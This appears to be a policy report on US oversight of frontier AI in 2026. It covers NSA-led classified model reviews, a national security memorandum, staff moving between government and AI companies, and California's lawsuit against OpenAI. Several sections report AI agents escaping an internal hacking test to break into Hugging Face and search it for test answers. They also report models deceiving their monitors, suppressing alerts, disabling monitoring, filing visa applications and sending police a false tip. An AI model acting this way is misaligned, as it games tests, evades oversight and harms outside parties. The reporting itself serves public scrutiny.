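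The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to its first trusted partners. That can come much earlier than public release, which news accounts often give as the end of the period. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations in April, two months before the public could use a model of that class. Under the order, the government could have seen it at most 30 days before those organisations did. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

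Most of the process is confidential. The order protects developers by requiring suitable nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms for any model they share. The test is classified, and officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn exactly how its model scored. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that classification could also let the government widen or narrow the review without telling anyone. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the voluntary approach but told PBS he was concerned that the order is vague about how the NSA chooses models.

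The order does not define a bad result or specify what happens after one. A high score on the hacking test brings a model into the review, but no score requires the developer to delay the release or repair the safeguards. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for releasing a model, so a developer could release one the day after hearing the government's concerns.

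In practice, few developers would risk it after the government used export controls against Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes quieter reviews since then: officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, the review can restrain developers considerably, but neither they nor the public know the conditions for passing.

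### Orders to assess the models and to adopt them faster

Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum for the military and the intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It says that earlier administrations slowed AI adoption through "undue bureaucracy", and it directs the agencies to keep up "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" so that their staff get the most advanced models "without delay". The agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures to ensure "rapid onboarding" of models from several suppliers.

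The NSA is both an intelligence agency and part of the defence department, so these instructions cover it. The memorandum also specifically required the NSA's director, within the same 120 days, to help develop security partnerships with willing AI companies, set up exchanges through which agencies share models and data, and submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The director, who decides which models need a review, is therefore also responsible for working with the companies that make them and for spreading models through the government.

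According to Horizon, the same NSA office, the AI Security Center, works with CAISI on evaluations and supplies expertise to an internal project on how to deploy leading commercial models safely on the most highly classified systems. As NSA director, General Joshua Rudd judges how dangerous a model's hacking skills are, and he also leads US Cyber Command, which directs the military's operations in cyberspace and could use those skills.

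Testers can still be careful when agencies are under pressure to adopt models quickly. The memorandum requires any AI the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing. It also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. A developer that kept supplying faulty models could arguably lose its contracts under that rule, which is more than the June order threatens. But one of those policies is that no company may have the power to disable a system the military depends on, or to prevent its use. After the quarrel with Anthropic, officials probably had that kind of conduct in mind when they wrote the contract rule.

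The memorandum also lets an agency head keep a supplier that breaks the rules, by waiving termination for up to a year, when the relationship is necessary for national security. "Operational imperatives" can be a reason, so the more an agency relies on a model, the stronger its case for an exception. The waiver must come with extra oversight and measures to reduce the risk, and the agency head must report it in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. The published text does not require anyone to tell Congress.

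The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include detecting and repairing malfunctions and attacks, but never uses the term again. Instructions for incident response may be in a classified annex due within 90 days. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil liberties group EPIC, says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

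### What the NSA is known to use

The best-documented case of the NSA using a model itself involves Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Two sources told Axios in April that the agency was using the model even though the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, and one said other parts of the department were using it too. How the NSA used it is unclear. Other organisations with access mostly searched their own systems for flaws to repair, and the NSA may have done the same, since its director is responsible for the security of classified and military networks. It could equally have looked for flaws in foreign systems. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

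In August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing programme. An assessor needs wide access, so the statement doesn't show that the NSA wants to use every model in its operations. But outsiders can't tell whether a developer has handed over a model for assessment, use or both, because no known public rule separates the two. The order refers to limits on the "use" of submitted models, but their terms are not public.

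### Why put the NSA in charge?

The NSA has skills that the rest of the government would struggle to reproduce. Horizon describes its technical cyber staff as among the government's strongest, and Budd praised its "world-class" expertise in his letter defending CAISI. CAISI, a small office with $10 million a year, can't easily match that, even though it has some of the best AI specialists in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

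Some of the knowledge testers need is also secret. To judge whether a model makes attacks on a power grid much easier, a tester would want to know which weaknesses hostile governments have already found and how they exploit them. The NSA collects that sort of information. CAISI's 2025 mandate was to lead unclassified evaluations, though its later agreements allow classified testing.

As a user of the models, the NSA also has a reason to look for faults, and its 2024 warning about Grok suggests that it takes them seriously. But the defence department later approved Grok for classified systems anyway, so a good assessor's warning does not always prevent a model's approval.

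The strongest objection is that a spy agency's interests may conflict with the public's. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software, the public is safest when the software's maker repairs it quickly, but an agency that breaks into foreign computers may prefer that it stay open. The June order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse to find flaws and coordinate repairs, led by the Treasury in consultation with the NSA. But the order contains no published rule on when the NSA must hand over a flaw it discovers while testing a developer's model.

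An interest in hacking tools need not make the NSA lenient, but it could affect which remedy the agency prefers. In the earlier illustration, acting cost $50 million and the possible public harm was $10 billion, so a disinterested office acted when the probability of harm exceeded 0.5%. Suppose the NSA can restrict other people's access while keeping its own, and values that advantage at $30 million. Its net cost falls to $20 million, and it would restrict access at any probability above 0.2%. Now suppose the remedy is a repair that makes the model worse at hacking for everyone, including the NSA, which loses $300 million of useful work. The cost rises to $350 million, and the agency would support the repair only above 3.5%. At a probability of 1%, it would gladly keep the model from others but would not want the model itself weakened. (This leaves out the harm that a faulty model could do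 to the agency.)

The June export controls fit that pattern, since the NSA had been pressing for them while agencies were adopting Mythos, but they fit an honest concern about foreign hackers equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need to know whether the NSA, after finding a dangerous ability that was also useful to it, demanded that the developer remove it, but the results of such a review would be classified.

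Secrecy could also favour some companies over others. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended the White House meeting on August 4, but one of Nolan's sources said that only a handful were present when the framework was discussed. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry fears that firms outside the briefing will not volunteer because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and their developers worry that customers may come to prefer products that look government-approved.

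Early access is valuable too, and the review lets the government help decide who gets it. A bank or software company that receives a powerful model weeks before its competitors do can repair its systems first. Officials may have good security reasons for every choice of partner, but nobody can check without a published list or criteria. In September, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption and the manipulation of AI systems. The secrecy that prompted these allegations also makes them hard to prove or disprove.

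The White House has not publicly explained why it keeps the framework private. Protecting the hacking test would be a sound reason to classify its questions and scores, but not obviously a reason to hide who reviews a model, how long the review takes or what a developer may do afterwards.

### OpenAI's case for a civilian evaluator

The choice of a defence agency was controversial from the start. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that, before the order, the White House's cyber office had discussed having the Pentagon lead safety testing of AI for federal, state and local governments. OpenAI published a different plan in the same week as the order. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that the company wanted civilian agencies to oversee the safety of the most capable models, with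 CAISI as the lead evaluator instead of the NSA.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes strengthening CAISI as the government's "primary institution for frontier AI safety" and building national rules on the state laws. A journalist's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, adds that CAISI's evaluation of the most capable models would be mandatory. The full paper, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, calls the order "an important step forward", but OpenAI regards it as a start and wants a federal system that will last.

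OpenAI has its own interests in this. It had worked with CAISI since 2024 and might expect an office mandated to help the industry to be easier to deal with than an intelligence agency. It was also selling models to the defence department, so it was arguing against being assessed by one of its own customers. But it also asked the government to give CAISI more resources and make its tests compulsory, which a company that simply wanted a weak evaluator would not do.

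Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of a bill for civilian oversight, told Nolan that AI governance belongs where people can see and question it, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". A civilian evaluator could still call on the NSA for classified tests, and Budd's letter recommends that the two offices work together. The NSA would then contribute its knowledge of attacks without deciding which models need a review.

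Moving the job to CAISI would leave other conflicts in place. The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers think this could clash with CAISI's safety work. CAISI also answers to the same president as the NSA. Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law, so White House officials could remove its director and stop its publications without anyone's permission.

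## The Hugging Face break-in: how Washington and California responded to the same incident

On July 11, 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and an unreleased prototype broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 two days earlier, in close consultation with federal officials. The agents were supposed to be taking a test of hacking ability inside OpenAI, which OpenAI (2026) said it had run without its usual filters against dangerous hacking. They found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and searched Hugging Face's database for the test's answers.

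California later alleged in its complaint that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing products. This damage was modest, and officials were more alarmed that OpenAI had lost control of its agents and had not noticed during the attack.

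The voluntary federal review covers new models that are nearly ready for launch. It was not designed to catch an incident like this one, which involved a prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

### Who discovered the break-in, and who told whom

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement by the time it published that notice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The dates of OpenAI's discovery and its first contact with Hugging Face come from a Reuters investigation, which relied partly on unnamed sources and is summarised in Paganini (2026).

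| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| By July 16 | Hugging Face alerts law enforcement and the public, without knowing whose agents they were |
| July 18–19 | OpenAI staff find the evidence in their own logs |
| About July 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face first discuss the break-in |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |
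| By July 23 | President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, has received a briefing |
| August 10 | House members ask OpenAI whether it has told any government agency |

OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Reuters' sources said this happened only after staff saw Hugging Face's notice. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can find proof in its own logs after someone else tells it where to look. OpenAI said Reuters' report contained several inaccuracies but did not specify them.

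The FBI therefore knew about the attack before OpenAI knew that it was the attacker. In June, federal officials had also learned about the flaw in Anthropic's safeguards from someone outside the company, Amazon's chief executive. Requiring developers to report would not have helped in the first week of the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report.

It is less clear when OpenAI first told the federal government. A White House official confirmed the briefing of Kratsios two days after the public announcement, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026), but that doesn't establish when OpenAI first made contact. In the August 10 letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), 29 House Democrats were still asking whether OpenAI had shared anything with government agencies and what internal rules it had for deciding. OpenAI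 replied on August 31, but the Office of Rep. Casar called the reply insufficient in a follow-up letter, partly because OpenAI had not released the logs.

The date of any notice to California is also uncertain. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter summarising a Politico report. But his office could have learned of the incident from the news rather than from a notice.

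### Why no reporting law applied

No AI safety law seems to have required OpenAI to tell anyone. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and California had concluded that the incident fell below SB 53's threshold, since the agents injured nobody and did no catastrophic damage. Arguably, the incident could still have fallen under SB 53's category for models that deceive their own developer. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not apply. The state would also have had to find that any deception materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

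Hugging Face, the victim, had clearer obligations. It promised to contact any affected customers or partners "as required", because ordinary data-breach rules can require a hacked company to warn people whose information an intruder has seen.

A broader definition of a reportable incident would have sent the case to a state office, but probably would not have made OpenAI disclose it any sooner. California allows 15 days from discovery. If OpenAI discovered its role on July 18, it had until August 2 to report, but it went public on July 21. Even New York's 72-hour limit would not have expired until July 21, unless Hugging Face's July 16 notice had already given OpenAI good reason to suspect its own agents. The week's delay came before OpenAI discovered its role. A reporting deadline does not shorten that period, but a rule requiring developers to monitor their internal tests might.

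Reporting to a state office could still have improved what OpenAI disclosed. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation and published their findings in August. In a September letter, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the investigation's terms and limited its data to one week of the operation. An official with legal powers could have asked for data from the other weeks.

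### Washington's response, from monitoring to a warning

The White House official said on July 23 that Kratsios was monitoring the situation. Within days, members of Congress had proposed a "Kill Switch Act" that would let federal authorities halt AI models, and six House members from both parties had proposed mandatory security audits for the most powerful models, according to a Reuters story republished by Rep. Lieu's office. In September, Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened a subcommittee investigation into how OpenAI had handled the breach, Axios reported.

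At the time of the break-in, the administration was still finishing its framework for reviewing new models. It presented the final version to companies on August 4, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, and the framework still had no process for reporting incidents publicly. Axios reported that the White House had earlier shared a draft with companies, which sent back proposed changes. Companies routinely comment on draft rules, but agencies usually publish the drafts so that everyone can comment, and the public never saw this one. Nobody outside those discussions knows whether incident reporting was ever in the text or whether any company asked to keep it out.

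On September 29, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The accord has no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump has called it "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

Days later, after meeting the companies' leaders, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael of the Pentagon. The Force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

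### An Anthropic model applies for visas

The Force got its first case within a week. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public web form during testing, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not hacked anything. Another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September and also contacted the Force on October 9.

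The Force responded the same day with a public statement telling every AI company to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. It called this process "not optional" and warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

The demand is broader than any state law because it has no threshold of death or damage, but it is also much vaguer. The Force did not define an incident, set a deadline in days, name a penalty or cite a law. It referred to the September accord and told companies to honour their obligations, so the only visible basis for a compulsory duty was a promise that Trump regarded as a moral commitment. A company that had not signed the accord would have even less reason to think itself bound.

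The visa applications did far less damage than the Hugging Face break-in but drew a much sharper federal response. The most obvious difference is that the State Department's website belongs to the government. The July break-in exposed the government itself to almost no harm (*E* in the earlier formula). The Force listed the protection of federal systems first among the government's responsibilities. This fits the hypothesis that a government is vigilant about risks to itself and slower to respond when a private company is the victim.

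There are other explanations. The Force did not exist in July, and a new body has reason to look firm in its first case. Developers had also disclosed a series of incidents in the weeks before, including six that OpenAI revealed in September along with its own framework for reporting misaligned behaviour (Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Curi and colleagues thought the growing number of incidents was putting pressure on Washington to act. The case also involved Anthropic, which the Pentagon was still blacklisting. But the Force applied its demand to all companies, so hostility to Anthropic can explain the tone better than the policy.

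Anthropic had reported the incidents a week or two after finding them, which would have met California's deadline if the state's law had applied. The response was a statement accusing it of "fraudulent" use of government systems. Other developers could conclude that they should report faster, or that minor incidents are not worth reporting. Without a penalty for silence, the second conclusion is tempting, although when a model contacts the government, it leaves evidence that officials may find themselves. On December 5, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reported that Anthropic had changed how it runs its tests.

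### The reporting system and the official who is to build it

The Force held its first official meeting on October 15. It adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including how to control models and who is accountable for them. According to a White House account reported by Bloomberg, the Force discussed no new laws or rules. The charter began a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI.

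Stan reports that Michael is to build the system developers will use to report to the government. It should provide early warning of problems such as breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). Neither the Force nor the Pentagon appears to have announced a working system by early December.

Michael had sold his xAI shares nine months before he received this task, but his job still creates an institutional conflict of interest because he negotiates with the companies that will report to the system he was assigned to build. His department had turned to OpenAI, among others, to replace Anthropic, and he wrote the memo calling Anthropic a security risk. He might play down a serious failure reported by OpenAI and exaggerate one reported by Anthropic. A developer could reasonably fear either bias even if he treated both reports fairly.

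The case for choosing Emil Michael is that he can act on what he learns. The Pentagon has technical staff, classified facilities and contracts with most of the leading developers. He told The Information, in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, that he would use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate with the government. The threat is credible after what happened to Anthropic in June. But a developer could give the Pentagon everything it asked for and still run its internal experiments carelessly, as OpenAI's relations with Washington in July suggest.

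The most important details are still undecided or unpublished, including who will read the reports and whether Michael's office will see them first. Sending every report to CAISI, the civilian testing centre, at the same time as the Pentagon would create much less of a problem than letting the Pentagon decide who receives them.

### OpenAI's federal business after the break-in

No federal agency is publicly known to have paused or reviewed a contract with OpenAI because of the break-in. The 29 House members asked the company 23 numbered questions, none about its government contracts.

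The Pentagon expanded its use of OpenAI's products on August 31, when it made ChatGPT available on GenAI.mil. Five days earlier, OpenAI had published a technical report acknowledging that its models had compromised parts of its own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. The department had planned the launch since February, and a chatbot that helps staff write memos is very different from a group of agents with their safeguards removed. An official could have reviewed the break-in carefully and decided that it had no bearing on ChatGPT, but the department has not published any such assessment.

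In August, the Pentagon was still phasing out Anthropic's models, and OpenAI was one of the companies taking over the work. Suspending OpenAI then would have left the military short of two leading suppliers at once. The government's own decision to drop Anthropic had made *L*, the formula's term for the harm from lost operations, unusually high that summer.

The White House also had a chance to impose conditions on OpenAI without changing any contract. The House members noted press reports that the company was about to preview its most powerful model to the White House for approval. By September OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Any conditions the White House set remain private.

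### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. SB 53 did not cover the incident, so he relied on older, more general laws.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public its work was safe and secure while it developed models that cheated, deceived their monitors and attacked other companies. He called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The second claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.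 Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure and the public, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

He wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also wants the defendants to return improperly obtained money, give up any profits from the practices, and each pay a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. Fifty-three violations by each of the two defendants would bring it to $265,000, but if the court found that each had misled a million customers, it could impose $5 billion.

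The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, leaving at least 53 undisclosed. This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and many of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor. But if the allegation is right, an investigation by an office with legal powers uncovered roughly three times as many incidents as OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily. This is the clearest evidence in the case that the recipient's identity and powers affect how much a government learns.

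OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The objection has some merit, since Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report it published a month later on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. Developers that publish less give prosecutors less evidence to cite. But Bonta also used the incidents OpenAI had not disclosed as evidence that it misled people, so withholding information is also legally risky.

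The suit was 19 days old on December 5, too early for a ruling on its merits. A court may find that a nuisance law written for other purposes does not apply to an AI experiment, or that Hugging Face's losses are not enough to support the state's case.

### A customer that sues

Parts of the California government are OpenAI customers. In February 2025 the California State University system announced that it would provide ChatGPT Edu, a version for universities, to its staff and to more than 460,000 students across its 23 campuses. If that deal was still in effect in November 2026, the state was suing one of its suppliers.

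This counts against the idea that a government which buys from a developer will not restrain it, but it is weaker evidence about how an office that does the buying would act. Bonta does not run the universities' technology, and his office would not have to find another chatbot for half a million people if OpenAI withdrew its product. California's voters elect him separately from the governor, so no one responsible for the state's purchases can order him to drop a case. No one handling the break-in in Washington had that independence from a government that needed OpenAI's models.

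Bonta had a different tie to the company. He was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business in 2025, under a binding agreement that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. A serious failure at OpenAI was embarrassing for him because it suggested that the agreement he had signed was too weak, and that could have made him slow to act. But in May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, had pressed him to revisit the deal. Suing let him show that he was willing to confront the company, and the agreement had given him a reason to watch it.

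### Explaining the difference

Washington's lack of legal powers explains part of the difference. Congress has passed no law on reporting AI incidents, and the Force cannot fine anyone. But the administration had found ways to intervene when it wanted to. In June it restricted Anthropic's models, and it later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) recounts. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chair helps to lead the Force, enforces a national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices that is similar to the law Bonta used. Blumenthal also raised the possibility of a federal crime in his letter. The lack of legal powers can explain why the government had no incident form for OpenAI to fill in, but not why it brought no public case.

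An emergency order could also have achieved less in July than in June. Anthropic's Fable 5 was on sale when officials learned of its flaw, and restricting access removed the immediate danger. By the time OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident, Hugging Face had stopped the attack, and OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototype. An export control would not have made OpenAI's next internal test safer. The two cases are therefore a poor measure of whether the administration favoured OpenAI over Anthropic.

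From July to September, the administration chose a private framework and then an accord without penalties, which fits a general preference for self-regulation well. That preference predates the government's largest commitments to these companies, since Trump revoked the 2023 duty to report safety tests in January 2025, six months before the Pentagon's $200 million awards. The government's dependence on the models cannot have caused this earlier policy, but it may have made officials less willing to change it after the break-in.

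Political incentives also differed, but not simply by party. On August 3, more than three months before Bonta sued, fifteen Republican attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its evidence, protect whistleblowers and immediately stop the kind of test that had led to the break-in (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). A letter takes much less effort than a lawsuit, but the demand to stop testing was stronger than anything the White House is known to have asked for. Although these officials belonged to the president's party, they acted more like Bonta than like the administration. Like him, they were responsible for protecting a state's residents, not for keeping the Pentagon supplied or winning a technological race with China.

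That does not prove that the need for OpenAI's models restrained Washington. No known document shows a federal official weighing a response to the break-in against the military's dependence on OpenAI, the way Hegseth weighed speed against imperfect alignment in his January memo. Washington's preference for self-regulation would probably have led to much the same response in July even without the contracts. Dependence better explains the purchases, since the Pentagon had a strong practical reason, but no ideological one, to launch ChatGPT on schedule without publicly asking what had gone wrong at its supplier.

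## Staff who move between government and AI developers

The US government's planned reporting system will need staff who understand powerful AI models. Most people with that knowledge have worked for a developer or could easily get a job at one. They might be lenient towards a past or future employer, but officials without such ties may be unable to tell a serious report from a trivial one.

### CAISI's four-day director

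In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, its model-testing centre, but he lasted only four days. The Washington Post, as summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still completing his onboarding when the department picked someone else, and that an official gave a vaguer explanation, thanking him but saying the department had decided to go in a different direction.

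The two accounts are compatible, but only the Post's gives a reason, which is plausible because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic weeks earlier. Nimitz Tech's newsletter *Weekly 04-27-2026* (2026) also cited concerns about Burns's ties to the company and treated the episode as a sign of how hard it is for the government to recruit technical staff.

There was a reasonable argument against appointing Burns. He would have overseen tests of his former employer's models, and other developers might have hesitated to give unreleased models to someone who had recently worked for a competitor. Recusal is the usual remedy, but it would have kept CAISI's director out of work on Mythos, the model that worried officials most.

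The administration was less strict about other ties. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and no one is reported to have objected to that. Emil Michael had kept his xAI shares for months while running the Pentagon's research and engineering. The likeliest explanation is that Burns's background counted against him because Anthropic was out of favour. If so, CAISI's remaining staff had a reason to avoid seeming sympathetic to Anthropic. That could make them too harsh on its models, whereas the usual worry about staff moves is that they make evaluators too lenient.

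Burns's replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Commerce Department introduced him as CAISI's "next Director", but when he resigned three months later, an official told Axios that the appointment had always been meant to be temporary. The department expected to name a successor within weeks but had still not done so in November, according to ABC News.

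### Advisers and officials who left for industry

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), led it when it signed its first testing agreements, including one with Anthropic. She left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic, where she ran a programme on socially beneficial uses of its models. There is no public evidence that she favoured the company while in office, and her new job was not in lobbying, but her successors know that a developer may one day want to hire them.

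Dean Ball advised the White House on AI from April to August 2025 and was the main author of its AI Action Plan, which called for deregulation and faster federal adoption of AI (Revolving Door Project's *Dean Ball*, a profile by an advocacy group critical of moves between government and industry). In July 2026 he became head of Strategic Futures, a new OpenAI team. He told Axios he would work on the company's policy for its most advanced models and on its internal governance (Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026)).

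Ball held similar views before he entered government, so the plan was not necessarily an attempt to win a job. The Revolving Door Project itself notes that he strongly opposed an earlier California safety bill in 2024. A company may hire an official because it already likes the official's views, in which case the job offer does not explain the policy.

Ball's contacts did not guarantee OpenAI a friendly hearing either. Within weeks of joining the company, he predicted that the administration would discourage the use of Chinese models by making it legally risky. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture for his employer's benefit, and Michael called Ball a "supreme village idiot" (Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*, 2026). Ball said he had not meant to recommend the approach. Anthropic's connections have been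 no more effective. The Pentagon's blacklisting of the company continued after it appointed Chris Liddell, a senior official in the first Trump White House, to its board (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*).

Some officials come from industry and go back to it. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, who oversees technology policy across the civilian agencies, worked for Palantir earlier in his career. In July 2026 he announced his return to the company (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*). His post is in the White House budget office, which in April had begun preparing rules to let agencies use Anthropic's Mythos. Palantir's military software runs Claude, but the company doesn't train leading models itself. A rule about developers' employees would therefore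 not cover him, although Palantir has a stake in whether the government keeps using those models.

Sriram Krishnan's record fits the capture argument less well. He came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, to become the White House's senior AI adviser. He helped broker the May 2026 testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*. So someone from the industry helped the testers see more, although the agreements were voluntary, as the companies would have wanted. In June he announced, without giving a reason, that he would leave at the end of the month (Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026)).

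### Two jobs at once

On June 13, 2025, the U.S. Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. They formed Detachment 201, a unit of part-time senior advisers meant to help the Army adopt new technology quickly. According to the Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), Andrew Bosworth and Shyam Sankar were the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir. Kevin Weil ran product development at OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had earlier led OpenAI's research, was advising Thinking Machines Lab. All four could keep those jobs, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Unveils Executive Innovation Corps, Taps Private Sector Tech Leaders as Advisers* (2025).

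Three days later, the Pentagon announced an award of up to $200 million to OpenAI. The timing is weak evidence of improper influence, because the Pentagon's AI office made the award, not the Army, and such agreements usually take longer than three days to negotiate. The Army commissioned three more executives on June 10, 2026. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) says the unit is meant to bring the private sector and the military closer together. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* credits the first group with strategic advice on the service's critical challenges. By then the Army was describing Weil as OpenAI's former product chief.

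The detachment doesn't receive safety reports, so its members cannot suppress them. The greater risk is that an Army officer who wants to stop using a developer's model may have to argue against a fellow officer who works or used to work for that developer.

Sacks had a more influential dual role. He was a venture capitalist who served as the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency while keeping private work. He could do both because he was a special government employee, a temporary official hired for no more than 130 days' work in any 365-day period. He was still in the job more than a year after his appointment, and critics asked how he was counting his days. In early 2026 he said that he had used up his time, and he became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October the AI portfolio went to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence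 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

The White House also appointed several technology executives to the council, including Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from the council, according to a White House statement quoted by ABC News. Zuckerberg and Brin will therefore help advise the president on the risks of their own companies' technology. The council can only advise, and its members know the technology well, but they have far more at stake than Michael did with his xAI shares.

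### What the ethics rules leave open

The rules that apply to most federal staff forbid specific conduct, but they do not forbid an official from taking a job with a developer after testing its models.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Section 208 of title 18 | An official must stay out of matters that affect a company in which the official owns shares, or with which the official is negotiating a job | Hopes of a job before any contact with the company |
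| Impartiality rule on former employers | For a year after leaving a company, an official should normally stay out of specific matters involving it, unless the agency gives permission | Policy for the industry as a whole, and everything after the year ends |
| Section 207 of title 18 | A former official may never represent others to the government on a specific matter he or she worked on; senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year | Taking the job, and giving advice behind the scenes |
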